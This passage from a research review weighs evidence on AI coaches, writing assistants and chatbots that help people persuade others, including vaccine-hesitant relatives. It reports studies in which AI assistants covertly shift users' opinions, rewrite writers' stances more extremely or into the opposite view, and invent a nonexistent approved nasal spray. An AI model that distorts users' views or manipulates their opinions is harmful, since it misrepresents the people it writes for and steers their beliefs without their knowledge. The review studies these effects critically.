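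The trial left out most of what was distinctive about Kokotajlo's proposal. The debaters had no history with the people they argued with and no details about them, and the tool gave advice only before the conversations. The trial is therefore weak evidence about a coach that follows the daughter's messages to her father and suggests the next one.

### Practising on a simulated listener

Other researchers have tried coaching on novices, usually through rehearsal with feedback. Most of these systems teach people to comfort or counsel others rather than persuade them, but the studies still test whether people can learn a conversational skill from an AI in about an hour.

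In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 Americans comfort an AI that played someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a death in the family. Each participant had three four-minute text conversations. Between conversations, one randomly chosen group got personalized feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. Another group watched two videos of a human coach (92 seconds in total), a third got both, and a control group got neither. A language model then scored the conversations on six habits. It added points for encouraging the other person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing understanding, and deducted points for giving unrequested advice, talking about oneself and dismissing the problem.

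Compared with the control group, the AI coach raised scores by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55, and the combination by 1.26. These are large effects for such brief training, although a minute and a half of video had more than half the effect of the AI coach. People also varied a lot in how much they improved. Only 21.6% of those with the AI coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of the control group.

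After coaching, the participants asked more questions and gave less advice, which people can do at any typing speed. Their improvement didn't come from writing more, since they wrote about 200 words per conversation before and after coaching, at about the same pace. They used one of the coach's recommended phrases in full in only 1.3% of conversations. This result is more hopeful for rehearsal than the debaters' trial, because here a person could copy the useful part of the AI's skill.

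The AI coach taught the same six habits that the scoring model rewarded, so participants may only have learned how to score well. To check this, the researchers asked 150 other people to compare pairs of conversations, and these raters usually preferred the ones with higher scores. For a gain as large as the AI coach's, 2.9 points on the study's scale, Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time. Their own statistical model suggests a figure closer to 58%, since it predicts 51% for a difference of one point and 65% for a difference of five. So outsiders can see the improvement, but they would often miss it. The raters only read the conversations, and no one in distress received any of this comfort, so the study can't show whether it would have made anyone feel better.

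The participants were poor judges of their own performance. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the scoring model rated 9% as having done so effectively. Participants' ratings of themselves were essentially unrelated to the model's ratings, which is another reason to distrust coached persuaders' own accounts of how well they did.

### Practice without feedback

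A coach's effect depends on whether it gives feedback or only plays the other person. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* with 94 novice counsellors in a single 75-minute session. All practised on simulated patients, and a random half also received comments on their replies, with suggested alternatives. Software then estimated how often each counsellor used certain skills well.

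Those who got feedback asked better questions and reflected more of what the patient had told them. Those who only practised improved at neither, and the share of their replies that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points. The groups differed in empathy by about 15 points, or 0.72 standard deviations. The software's labels were imperfect, but the errors should affect both groups alike.

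Louie and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the decline. The simulated patients were sceptical of advice, so counsellors in both groups learned to give bad advice less often. But the patients reacted to empathy in much the same way as to its absence, so counsellors without feedback had no reason to keep trying to be empathic. If this is right, people learn to do whatever works on the simulation. If a chatbot playing a father gives in when his daughter quotes a statistic, she will learn to quote statistics, whether or not they persuade her real father. Language models tend to be too agreeable for this role. According to Stanford HAI's *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026), the same team had to write rules to make its simulated patients hesitant and slow to open up, and had the system check every reply against those rules.

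Confidence rose modestly in both groups, and feedback made no clear difference to it. The counsellors who only practised became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings, by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale, but the software measured no improvement in their reflections and a decline in their empathy. People who feel more prepared after role-play may therefore have become worse at listening.

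*IMBUE* (2024) comes closer to persuasion. It tested a system for rehearsing awkward requests and disagreements with 86 people, who each described two difficult conversations in their own lives, such as one with a boss. They rehearsed the first with a chatbot that the researchers had made hard to convince. Everyone had a standard worksheet from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to describe the facts, express how they feel, ask clearly for what they want and negotiate. Half also got suggestions and comments from the AI as they wrote.

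Participants' use of these skills improved by 17.6% with feedback and by 0.1% without it. Their confidence about the conversation rose by 43.6% with feedback and by 16.9% without it. In their second, harder conversation, their skill seemed to carry over, but their confidence did not rise significantly. The evidence that skill carried over is thin, because the researchers had no earlier attempt at the second conversation and instead compared it with the first attempt at the other one. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The system that gave the feedback also did the scoring.

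The researchers didn't try to find out whether any of the bosses agreed. They say they would count it as a poor result if someone won a negotiation but lost their composure. Keeping one's composure is a sensible aim for therapy, but a person could do very well by this measure without persuading anyone.

A longer trial used human examiners instead of software. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 22 of 50 British medical students access to SimPatient, a chatbot that plays a patient, on top of their usual training, and asked them to complete at least ten 20-minute sessions over three months. The SimPatient group gained 4.4 points more than the other students in the communication part of their regular practical exam, but the confidence interval ran from −13.6 to 22.4. Scores at the start varied by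 about 23 points from student to student, so the trial can't rule out either moderate harm or a very large benefit. The students also used an early version without the automatic feedback since added, so their training was closer to that of the practice-only half of the counselling trial.

Other trials with medical students had mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite one with 56 students, in which those who practised on simulated patients scored 86.8 in a practical exam, compared with 73.6 for those who did ordinary role-play. In another, with 378 students, those who trained with an AI reported slightly less improvement than those who trained with human actors. The second trial was much larger, but it relied on students' opinions of their own skills, which were nearly worthless in Kumar and colleagues' data.

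The contest between AI and experts provides little evidence that better listeners are more persuasive. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. They also cite a large study in which adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. The persuaders in the contest chose their own approach, so those who told stories may have differed in other ways. Between relatives, better listening may also keep the conversation going long enough to have an effect. Researchers would need to test separately whether a coach that makes people more empathic also makes them more persuasive.

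### Bargaining and selling

Negotiation offers a more objective measure of success than a rating, because the two sides either agree on a price or they don't. *ACE* (2024) describes an AI coach, also called ACE, that teaches people to haggle. In the main experiment, 374 Americans first tried to buy a used car from a chatbot. Some then got feedback from ACE, some got generic advice from GPT-4, and some got nothing. They all then negotiated the price of a summer sublet with a chatbot, without help.

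ACE's feedback came from rules that the researchers had worked out with negotiation instructors. It told buyers off for accepting too quickly, for example, or for making an offer without giving a reason. Some of the rules are simple arithmetic. If the seller names a price S first, the buyer's opening offer O should satisfy

**(S + O) / 2 ≤ T**

where T is the price the buyer hopes to pay. The idea is that the two sides often meet in the middle. If the seller asks $14,000 and the buyer hopes to pay $12,000, the buyer should open at $10,000 or less.

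Buyers who got feedback from ACE paid an average of $7,528 for the sublet, about 4% less than the $7,827 paid by those who got none. Those who got GPT-4's generic advice paid $7,751, which was not clearly better than no advice. This is a reason to doubt negotiation tips from an ordinary chatbot, though newer models may give better ones. The sublet was a new situation and the buyers had no help during it, so those coached by ACE must have learned something they could use elsewhere. This is good evidence that an AI can teach novices to negotiate better.

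But the seller was also a chatbot. To stop it from giving in at once, the researchers gave it a temporary minimum price and lowered this to its real minimum after several turns. A buyer who learned to hold out would therefore do well largely because of this setup. A human landlord might also lower the price, or might take offence and rent to someone else. Haggling is also a narrow form of persuasion, since a seller can accept a lower price without changing their mind about what the flat is worth.

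Results from negotiations between several parties are less encouraging. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared negotiating without AI help to negotiating with access to an AI advisor, an AI coach, or an AI delegate that negotiates on the person's behalf. Unassisted people scored 0.179 on the study's measure of individual outcomes. Access to the coach added 0.009, with a standard error of 0.015, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about a tenth to a gain of about a fifth. The delegate's estimated benefit was three times as large, but the true effect could also be zero. These estimates include any people who ignored the help, so they may understate its effect on those who use it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites research in which participants preferred an advisor that left them in control, although they did better with a delegate.

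The best evidence from real listeners comes from sales and predates today's language models. *Coaching Sales Agents?* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports three randomised field experiments with two financial technology companies, in which an AI coach analysed agents' conversations with customers and told them how to improve. In the first experiment, 429 agents trained with either the AI or a human manager. Having the AI instead of a manager improved later sales most for agents in the middle of the company's rankings. Those at the bottom gained little because the AI gave them more feedback than they could absorb, and those at the top because they disliked taking advice from it.

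In the second experiment, 100 low-ranked agents used a version of the AI that gave less feedback, and their performance improved substantially. In the third, with 451 agents from the top and bottom of the rankings, human managers passed on the AI's feedback. Both groups did better this way than with the AI or a manager alone, and the low-ranked agents gained more.

These experiments measured what customers did, which the trials with simulated listeners couldn't. They also suggest that a coach's value depends on who uses it, so the result for elite debaters may not apply to average persuaders. Novices aren't necessarily the easiest people to help, since a beginner who gets 20 comments on one conversation may gain nothing from them. The main weakness is that Luo and colleagues compared the AI only with human coaches, so their results show when an AI is the better coach but not how much either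 kind of coaching helps.

A more recent field trial, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, may help with that. This registered experiment at a large technology company began in June 2024 and is due to end in December 2026. The researchers plan to measure how often employees pitch to customers, how often they win the business, and how satisfied the customers are. Sales staff are convenient subjects because their employers already record whether customers buy. Testing a coach for political or health conversations would take more work. Researchers could coach a random half of a group of new canvassers, then survey the people they all visited about their views, ideally some weeks later and without mentioning the visit.

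## Does AI help with wording win people over?

The debaters in the coaching trial had to type every word themselves, but ordinary users can send what a model writes, which seems to make their messages slightly more persuasive. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), AI models wrote political paragraphs from people's own notes. These moved readers 1.41 points further on a 0–100 scale than paragraphs the same people had written alone. The result is compatible with the earlier experiments by Bai and colleagues, which were too imprecise to rule out a gain of this size. But the AI's paragraphs also gave readers a different and often less accurate picture of the writer.

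### How AI changes the impression a writer makes

In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals picked at random from a list of 100. They rated their agreement, listed their reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o) then wrote a paragraph for them. It worked from the rating alone, from the bullet points, or from the finished paragraph, which it was told to "rewrite" or "improve". The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's text until it reflected their opinion.

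The participants edited the AI's text only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph for explaining their opinion to someone, and in about 16% they preferred their own. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's version to save effort. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

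Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The researchers left out cases where the writer had preferred their own version, since in real life they would not have sent the AI's version.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| Text is clear | +9.5 |
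| Text is relevant | +8.7 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's political opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |
| Writer is open to changing their mind | −0.8 |

Readers also took the AI-assisted writers to be richer and better educated. The odds of a higher rating for education rose more than fivefold.

The three models had similar effects, so the persuader's choice of chatbot seems to matter little. The material they give it matters more. Across the 20 impressions that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating, 10.2 when it had bullet points, 6.0 when it improved a finished paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote one.

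AI also changed raters' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Writers who seemed unconfident in their own words (the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who seemed very confident (the 90th) gained 2.6. Part of this difference is probably a statistical artefact, because if a paragraph scored low due to harsh raters, almost any second version would score higher.

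### Are readers more persuaded?

To find out whether these impressions matter, Röttger and colleagues ran a persuasion study with 7,996 new readers. Each read five paragraphs and rated their agreement with a political proposal before and after each one. Two paragraphs were in people's own words, and two were AI versions based on the writers' bullet points. The fifth was a control text on an unrelated subject, such as lighthouses.

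The researchers did not choose the paragraphs at random. Using the ratings from the main study, they calculated how far the AI had altered readers' impressions of each writer, which they call distortion:

**distortion = average of |rating of AI version − rating of writer's own version| over the 20 impressions**

They then looked at the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least. The AI version moved readers 2.87 points further than the writer's own in the most distorted pairs, but had no detectable advantage in the least distorted ones.

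Trust followed a similar pattern. In a separate study, 802 readers received 20p for each paragraph they read and could pass some of it to the writer. The researchers told them that the writer would get three times what they passed on and could send some back. On average, readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more than unassisted ones. The difference was 2.49p for the most distorted pairs and 0.58p for the least distorted.

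Röttger and colleagues conclude that the extra trust and persuasion come from AI that distorts, not from AI assistance as such, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Their measure counts any change as distortion, even an improvement, and by far the largest change in the main study was in how informative the text seemed. If AI added facts to a paragraph, it would therefore score as highly distorted, and the experiments on direct AI persuasion give good reason to expect it to be more persuasive too.

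The most distorted pairs probably include many in which the writer's own paragraph was poor. If so, the study may mainly show that AI helps weak writers a lot and competent ones hardly at all. To settle this, researchers would need to produce two equally well-written versions of one person's opinion, one more distorted than the other, and randomly assign readers to one of them.

### The writer's own case, or a different one?

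In the main study, participants answered some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them, such as how confident they were. Readers' impressions matched these answers less well when AI had written the paragraph, so the AI was not simply conveying a confidence that the writers had failed to get across. Still, the participants approved the texts and often said the AI had captured their opinion better, which offers some support for the idea that it was making their own case better than they could. A persuader who believed this might not mind some distortion.

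The ratings can't show whether the arguments changed too. A text may seem more informative because the model explained the writer's reasons well or because it added new ones. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined the texts themselves. The researchers had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using an expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and they moved the essays in a common direction, even when told only to correct the grammar.

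In one essay, a student argued that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed the "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The edited text still concluded that America was not ready, but the reason it gave now supported the opposite conclusion. The expert's comments may have prompted some of the deeper changes, but a persuader who skimmed this edit could easily send an argument against their own position.

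AI assistance can also make people's writing more neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who had the model write much of their essay, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than among people without access. These heavy users felt the essays were less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. They had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

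Different tasks may explain why this seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues' finding that AI makes writers look more extreme. Their participants had already taken a position, and the model was given that position. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay on money and happiness may never tell it what they think. A model may well strengthen an opinion it is given but write a balanced essay when it isn't given one.

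In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025) had 103 people from India and the United States write comments on homophobic and Islamophobic discussion threads. Some wrote alone, and others had GPT-4 rework their drafts. Readers judged the co-written comments more constructive in 64% of comparisons, and the writers accepted 62% of the model's suggestions unchanged. But in 12 cases, about one in eight, GPT-4 changed the writer's opinion. Mixed opinions are especially easy to misrepresent. For example, one Indian participant supported protecting LGBTQ people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage, and GPT-4's version supported same-sex marriage.

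The readers in this study judged only how constructive the comments were, so the results don't show whether anyone changed their mind. When GPT-4 itself judged which comments were more constructive, it gave more weight to politeness and balance than people did, and less to logic and facts. So a persuader who asks a model to make a message "constructive" may get something more conciliatory than the audience wants.

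For the daughter, losing her own voice may matter more than any gain in clarity. Abdulhai and colleagues found that general edits by AI cut the number of pronouns by 40% to 60%, and that the models relied less on personal experience and more on statistics and logic. Her father, unlike strangers who read one anonymous paragraph, can notice that the message doesn't sound like her, and he may trust it less if he realises that a machine wrote it.

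### Why warnings and instructions did not help

The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study wanted only some of these changes. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average tolerance was 80.8 for AI making their writing clearer, but only 35.0 for AI making their political opinions seem more extreme. Yet they usually approved paragraphs in which AI had done both. They may not have known that their opinions seemed more extreme, or they may have accepted this in exchange for better prose.

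The researchers showed some of 669 new writers a pop-up warning before they edited the AI's text and again before they chose between the two versions. The warnings covered unwelcome effects, such as seeming more extreme, welcome ones, such as seeming clearer, or both. No type of warning clearly changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it.

Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that ignorance is not the explanation. But a general warning doesn't show writers which sentence overstates their view. Writers know what they meant, so they may read their doubts into a text that doesn't express them. They might have reacted differently if they had seen how a stranger described the opinion in that particular paragraph.

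In a further study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to change the AI's output instead. They added 113 words to its instructions, explaining that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance. Perceived extremity rose by 6.2 points with this instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction probably failed because the models had only bullet points to work from and couldn't tell how strongly the writer would have put the case.

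A more elaborate method gave the system a target. The researchers trained one model to predict where readers would place an AI-written paragraph on a scale from 0 (against the proposal) to 100 (for it). They trained another to predict, from the bullet points, where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. The AI then produced ten candidate paragraphs, and software chose the one with the lowest penalty:

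**penalty = w × |d|, where d = |candidate's predicted position − 50| − |writer's predicted position − 50|**

The weight w was 0.688 if the candidate text was more extreme than the writer and 0.448 if it was more moderate, because more writers objected to seeming too extreme than too moderate. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would come across as a 70. A candidate text at 80 is 10 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 6.9, while one at 60 is 10 points too moderate and gets a penalty of 4.5, so the software would choose the one at 60.

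This method cut the increase in perceived extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%. It also reduced the AI's boost to their perceived confidence and clarity by about 27% each. Readers who found a writer extreme also tended to find them confident (a correlation of 0.60), so it is hard to reduce one impression without the other.

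Röttger and colleagues suspect the problem starts in training, where companies reward models for text that people like. If so, fixing it could make a company's product less popular. The researchers did not test whether the milder paragraphs were less persuasive.

### Suggestions in the middle of an argument

These writers finished their text before anyone could reply. An AI that makes suggestions during a conversation can take account of what the other person has just said. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*. They ran the experiment in October 2022 with GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

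The researchers had 1,574 Americans chat online, each with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In randomly chosen pairs, one partner had an AI assistant. At every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and suggested three rewordings. One restated the other person's point to show understanding, another acknowledged that their view was legitimate, and a third made the message more polite. The user could send or edit any of these, or keep the original.

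Users accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time. When the user had received at least one suggestion, the partner rated the quality of the conversation about 4 points higher than people in chats without the assistant did. Partners also became about 2.5 points more willing to respect their political opponents' views, or about 6 points in chats long enough for four suggestions, which only 44% of participants had. Users did not have better conversations, but their respect for opponents rose about as much as their partners' did. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no lasting effects.

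People's views on gun laws moved slightly in these conversations, but no further with the assistant than without it. This result doesn't rule out persuasion through live suggestions, because Argyle and colleagues designed the assistant to change a message's tone and keep its content. Their analysis found that the topics stayed the same. The assistant therefore gave users no new facts or arguments, which seem to be what makes direct AI persuasion work. An assistant built to persuade could look up a figure, answer an objection or suggest which point to press next.

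In the experiment, people who felt better understood did not change their minds any more than others did. This fits the evidence on listening from the contest between AI and experts. Making the father feel heard may keep the conversation friendly without making him any more willing to accept the vaccine.

More recent work gives little reason to revise these figures. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still relies on this experiment for its evidence on live rewording. It also cites a 2025 test on the discussion platform adhocracy+, in which software that recommended comments to users increased participation. The software helped people find comments worth answering but did not help them word their replies.

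### When the assistant changes the writer's mind

Writing with AI can also change the opinion of the person who uses it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the suggestions positive about social media for some of these writers and negative for the rest.

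People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the position it supported. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

The participants did most of the writing themselves, composing 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help and accepting only 11.5% whole. The assistant most influenced the writing of people who finished quickly, but those who took four to six minutes also leaned towards its side. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

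Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *Reactive Writers*. They analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant, showing them replays of their sessions. They found that writers spent less effort coming up with their own points and more on deciding whether they agreed with the suggestions. One participant said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. Another came to trust the assistant enough to accept suggestions without reading them to the end.

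Some people who rejected a suggestion were still influenced by it, because they went on to write a rebuttal and so took up the assistant's topic. Participants felt in control because they could delete whatever they liked, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. The assistant supplied about 31% of the text, yet people who used it finished only about 7.5% sooner than those who wrote without one.

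Just reading an AI's suggestions may be enough to change someone's view. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports on a newer experiment, led by researchers at Cornell University, in which people answered questions about issues such as the death penalty while a biased autocomplete tool suggested answers. Their views moved towards the tool's position even if they used none of its text, and warning them about the bias did not help. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and that about 30% of participants accepted no suggestions. The shift among these participants is more striking because people who reject every suggestion are probably more likely than others to disagree with the tool.

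Half a point is about an eighth of that scale's range, whereas the gain from AI drafting in Röttger and colleagues' persuasion study was 1.41 points out of 100. The two figures measure different things, and the autocomplete tool was biased on purpose, but the comparison suggests that a slanted assistant could influence its user more than it helps the user influence others.

Unlike these assistants, a persuasion coach normally argues the side its user chooses. Jakesch and colleagues had trouble keeping GPT-3 on its assigned side. When a writer argued strongly for the opposite view, the model began to take that view too, so the researchers had to insert a hidden reminder before the writer's latest sentence. A coach that argues its user's side is unlikely to turn the daughter against vaccination, but it might make her more certain of her view. The effect could be larger for a campaign volunteer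 who has no firm view on an issue and spends an afternoon drafting messages about it with an AI.

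## Can AI help persuade people to accept vaccines?

Vaccination is useful for studying persuasion because clinics record who gets vaccinated, so researchers don't have to rely on surveys. Few trials have used these records. Most rely on people's own estimates of how likely they are to get vaccinated or to vaccinate their children. Most also test chatbots that talk to hesitant people directly, rather than coaches that help someone else talk to them.

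### Chatbots for hesitant people

Some early vaccine chatbots followed a script. In an experiment by Altay and colleagues, French participants spent five minutes choosing questions about COVID-19 vaccines and reading the chatbot's answers. Their attitudes to the vaccines and their intentions to get vaccinated both improved. *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) repeated the experiment with people in the UK who were neutral about the vaccines or against them, and found gains of a similar size. But a comparison group that read the same questions and answers in a random order improved just as much. The information seems to have persuaded people, and choosing the questions had no detectable additional effect.

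A chatbot that beats no information at all may therefore work no better than a leaflet, and some chatbots have not beaten even no information. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* reports trials from early 2022, before ChatGPT, with 2,045 people in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore who were responsible for children or older people with missed or delayed vaccinations. After a week, 4.3% of the Thai parents and guardians with a chatbot had lost confidence that the vaccine worked, compared with 17% of those without one. In Hong Kong, however, 26% of those with a chatbot had become less willing to accept the vaccine for a child, compared with 12% of those without one. In Singapore, 29% of those with a chatbot had lost confidence in the vaccine's safety, compared with 10%. The chatbot made no clear difference among those responsible for older people in Hong Kong.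 The trials measured several outcomes in several groups, so chance could easily produce a few results this strong in either direction, and they are weak evidence of both harm and benefit.

Language models can answer unscripted questions, which should give them an advantage over a leaflet. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK. HPV, the human papillomavirus, causes cervical and several other cancers, and the vaccine prevents about 90% of them. As far as the parents knew, their children had not had the vaccine. On average, the parents put the likelihood of vaccinating their child within a year at 27 out of 100.

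About a week later, the researchers randomly split the parents into four equal groups. One group got no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading official material from their own country's health service. The other two groups talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o. The researchers had told it to encourage vaccination and had given it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote in its usual style for one group and kept to three sentences per message for the other. The table compares each group's intentions with those of the group that got no message.

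| | Straight afterwards (standard deviations) | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | +0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) | higher | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |
| Chatbot, usual style | +0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Chatbot, short messages | +0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) | higher | no clear difference |

Both versions of the chatbot worked at first, but the official material did at least as well and was the only one with a detectable effect at 45 days (5.88 points on the 0–100 scale, according to ReachMD). This doesn't prove that the official material's effect lasts longer than the chatbot's, because Sehgal and colleagues recruited fewer parents than planned, and an effect can be detectable in one group but not another even when the true effects are similar.

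The chatbot had access to parents' main objection, and parents found it more empathetic than the official material when it wrote in its usual style, but neither advantage made it more persuasive. The version limited to short messages had the smallest immediate effect, possibly because it gave parents the least information. It wrote about 370 words per conversation, compared with 820 for the other version and roughly 600 to 700 in the official material.

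The comparison may even make the chatbots look more effective than they were. In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents started the session but left before giving a final rating, compared with 20 in the other two groups. The researchers estimated the missing ratings statistically, but this can't fully correct for any parents who left because the chatbot annoyed them.

None of the three approaches led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated, or to click on a link for booking an appointment. But the trial could have missed a real effect. By day 45, 82 of the 893 parents still answering (about 9%) said their child had been vaccinated. By a rough calculation, a chatbot would have had to double that rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six weeks is also a short time to arrange an appointment.

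In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, Sehgal says a positive result would have been easy to get by comparing the chatbot with nothing or with something very weak. Comparisons with official material can also be uneven. Sehgal and colleagues describe an American trial in which a chatbot based on GPT-4 raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. But the parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and they reported their intentions in the same sitting.

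### From willing to vaccinated

The best evidence that a language model can affect vaccination itself comes from China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 middle-school classes to either a chatbot or the usual local health promotion, and analysed answers from 2,671 parents of girls in those classes. Parents in the chatbot group could use it whenever they liked for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% had booked a vaccination for their daughter or had her vaccinated, compared with 1.8% of the other parents. That is about one extra booking or vaccination for every 19 parents offered the chatbot.

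Most of these were bookings, which the parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other group. Many parents wanted a version of the vaccine that was in short supply and often took half a year or more to get, so some of those who booked may have been vaccinated later, and others may have given up.

The chatbot doesn't seem to have changed parents' minds about whether to vaccinate. The share who were willing fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it. Confidence in the vaccine rose a little in both, and neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. But parents who used the chatbot improved their scores on a ten-question knowledge test by 0.7 points more than the other group, and 49.1% of them consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared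 with 17.6% of the others.

Most parents were willing from the start but hardly any had acted, so the chatbot probably helped willing parents follow through. It could tell them where to go and how to book, and address their worries about side effects, which they asked about most. Hou and colleagues also sent parents in the chatbot group a link every four days, while the other parents got nothing similar. The researchers acknowledge that these reminders alone may have kept the vaccine on parents' minds. A trial could measure how much the conversation added by sending both groups reminders, one with a link to the chatbot and the other with a link to a leaflet.

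The two HPV trials had nearly opposite results. In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, parents became more willing to have their children vaccinated but were no more likely to report a vaccination. Parents in Hou and colleagues' trial booked more vaccinations without becoming more willing. The trials differed in many ways, including the country, the cost of the vaccine and the time parents had with the chatbot. Still, together they suggest that a rise in stated intentions is a poor guide to how many vaccinations a chatbot will lead to.

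Practical obstacles also limit what persuasion can achieve for other health decisions. Sehgal and colleagues cite a trial in which a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test for bowel cancer but no more willing to have a colonoscopy, which takes far more time and trouble. They also cite two Chinese trials in which chatbots increased pneumonia vaccination and HIV self-testing. Those chatbots relied wholly or partly on fixed rules and were part of a health service that could follow up when someone showed interest.

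An AI coach could use this evidence without being especially eloquent. If the father opposes the flu vaccine, his daughter has to change his mind, and a good official web page may help her as much as a long conversation with a chatbot. But if he is half willing and just hasn't got round to having the vaccine, the coach's most useful suggestion may be that she book the appointment and offer to drive him.

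### Drafting for health workers

Health workers already use language models to write for the public. Training slides in the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *AI in Action* (2025) show them how to ask ChatGPT for a message about childhood vaccines by giving it a role, background material, steps to follow and a description of the result they want. The sample request asks for evidence, citations and a call to action. Research on whether such messages persuade better than those health agencies write themselves has so far mostly used readers' ratings.

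Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Working with AI to persuade*, first checked how often GPT-3 could write a usable message about COVID-19 vaccination. Of 92 messages, 22 were accurate, relevant and persuasive enough to use without changes. The model did best when given examples of official messages, but even then fewer than a third were usable. One message described a nonexistent COVID-19 nasal spray as approved by regulators. GPT-3 was trained on text written before the pandemic, so newer models should do much better, but people still need to check each message.

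The researchers then compared ten of GPT-3's best messages with ten from the CDC. Each of 852 Americans read one message without knowing who wrote it. Readers rated GPT-3's messages as more effective and their arguments as stronger, and had a better opinion of vaccination after reading them than after reading the CDC's. The difference in opinion was largest among unvaccinated people, whose average on a nine-point scale was 0.50 after a GPT-3 message and −0.39 after one from the CDC. Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, this difference is better evidence of persuasion than the ratings are, but they measured it only within minutes of people reading a single message.

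GPT-3 had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers selected roughly the best tenth of its messages but did not filter the CDC's. A person who wrote 92 messages and kept the best ten would probably also do better than usual. The result is therefore evidence for having the model write many drafts and a person who knows the subject discard most of them, not for sending whatever the model writes first.

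In a further experiment with 1,496 people, the researchers labelled the messages, sometimes falsely, as coming from the CDC, a doctor or AI, or gave no source. Without a label, GPT-3's messages scored 3.93 out of 5 for the strength of their arguments and the CDC's scored 3.60. When GPT-3's messages carried the AI label, their score fell to 3.60, so readers' dislike of the source cancelled the messages' advantage. However, the labels made no clear difference to people's attitudes to vaccination.

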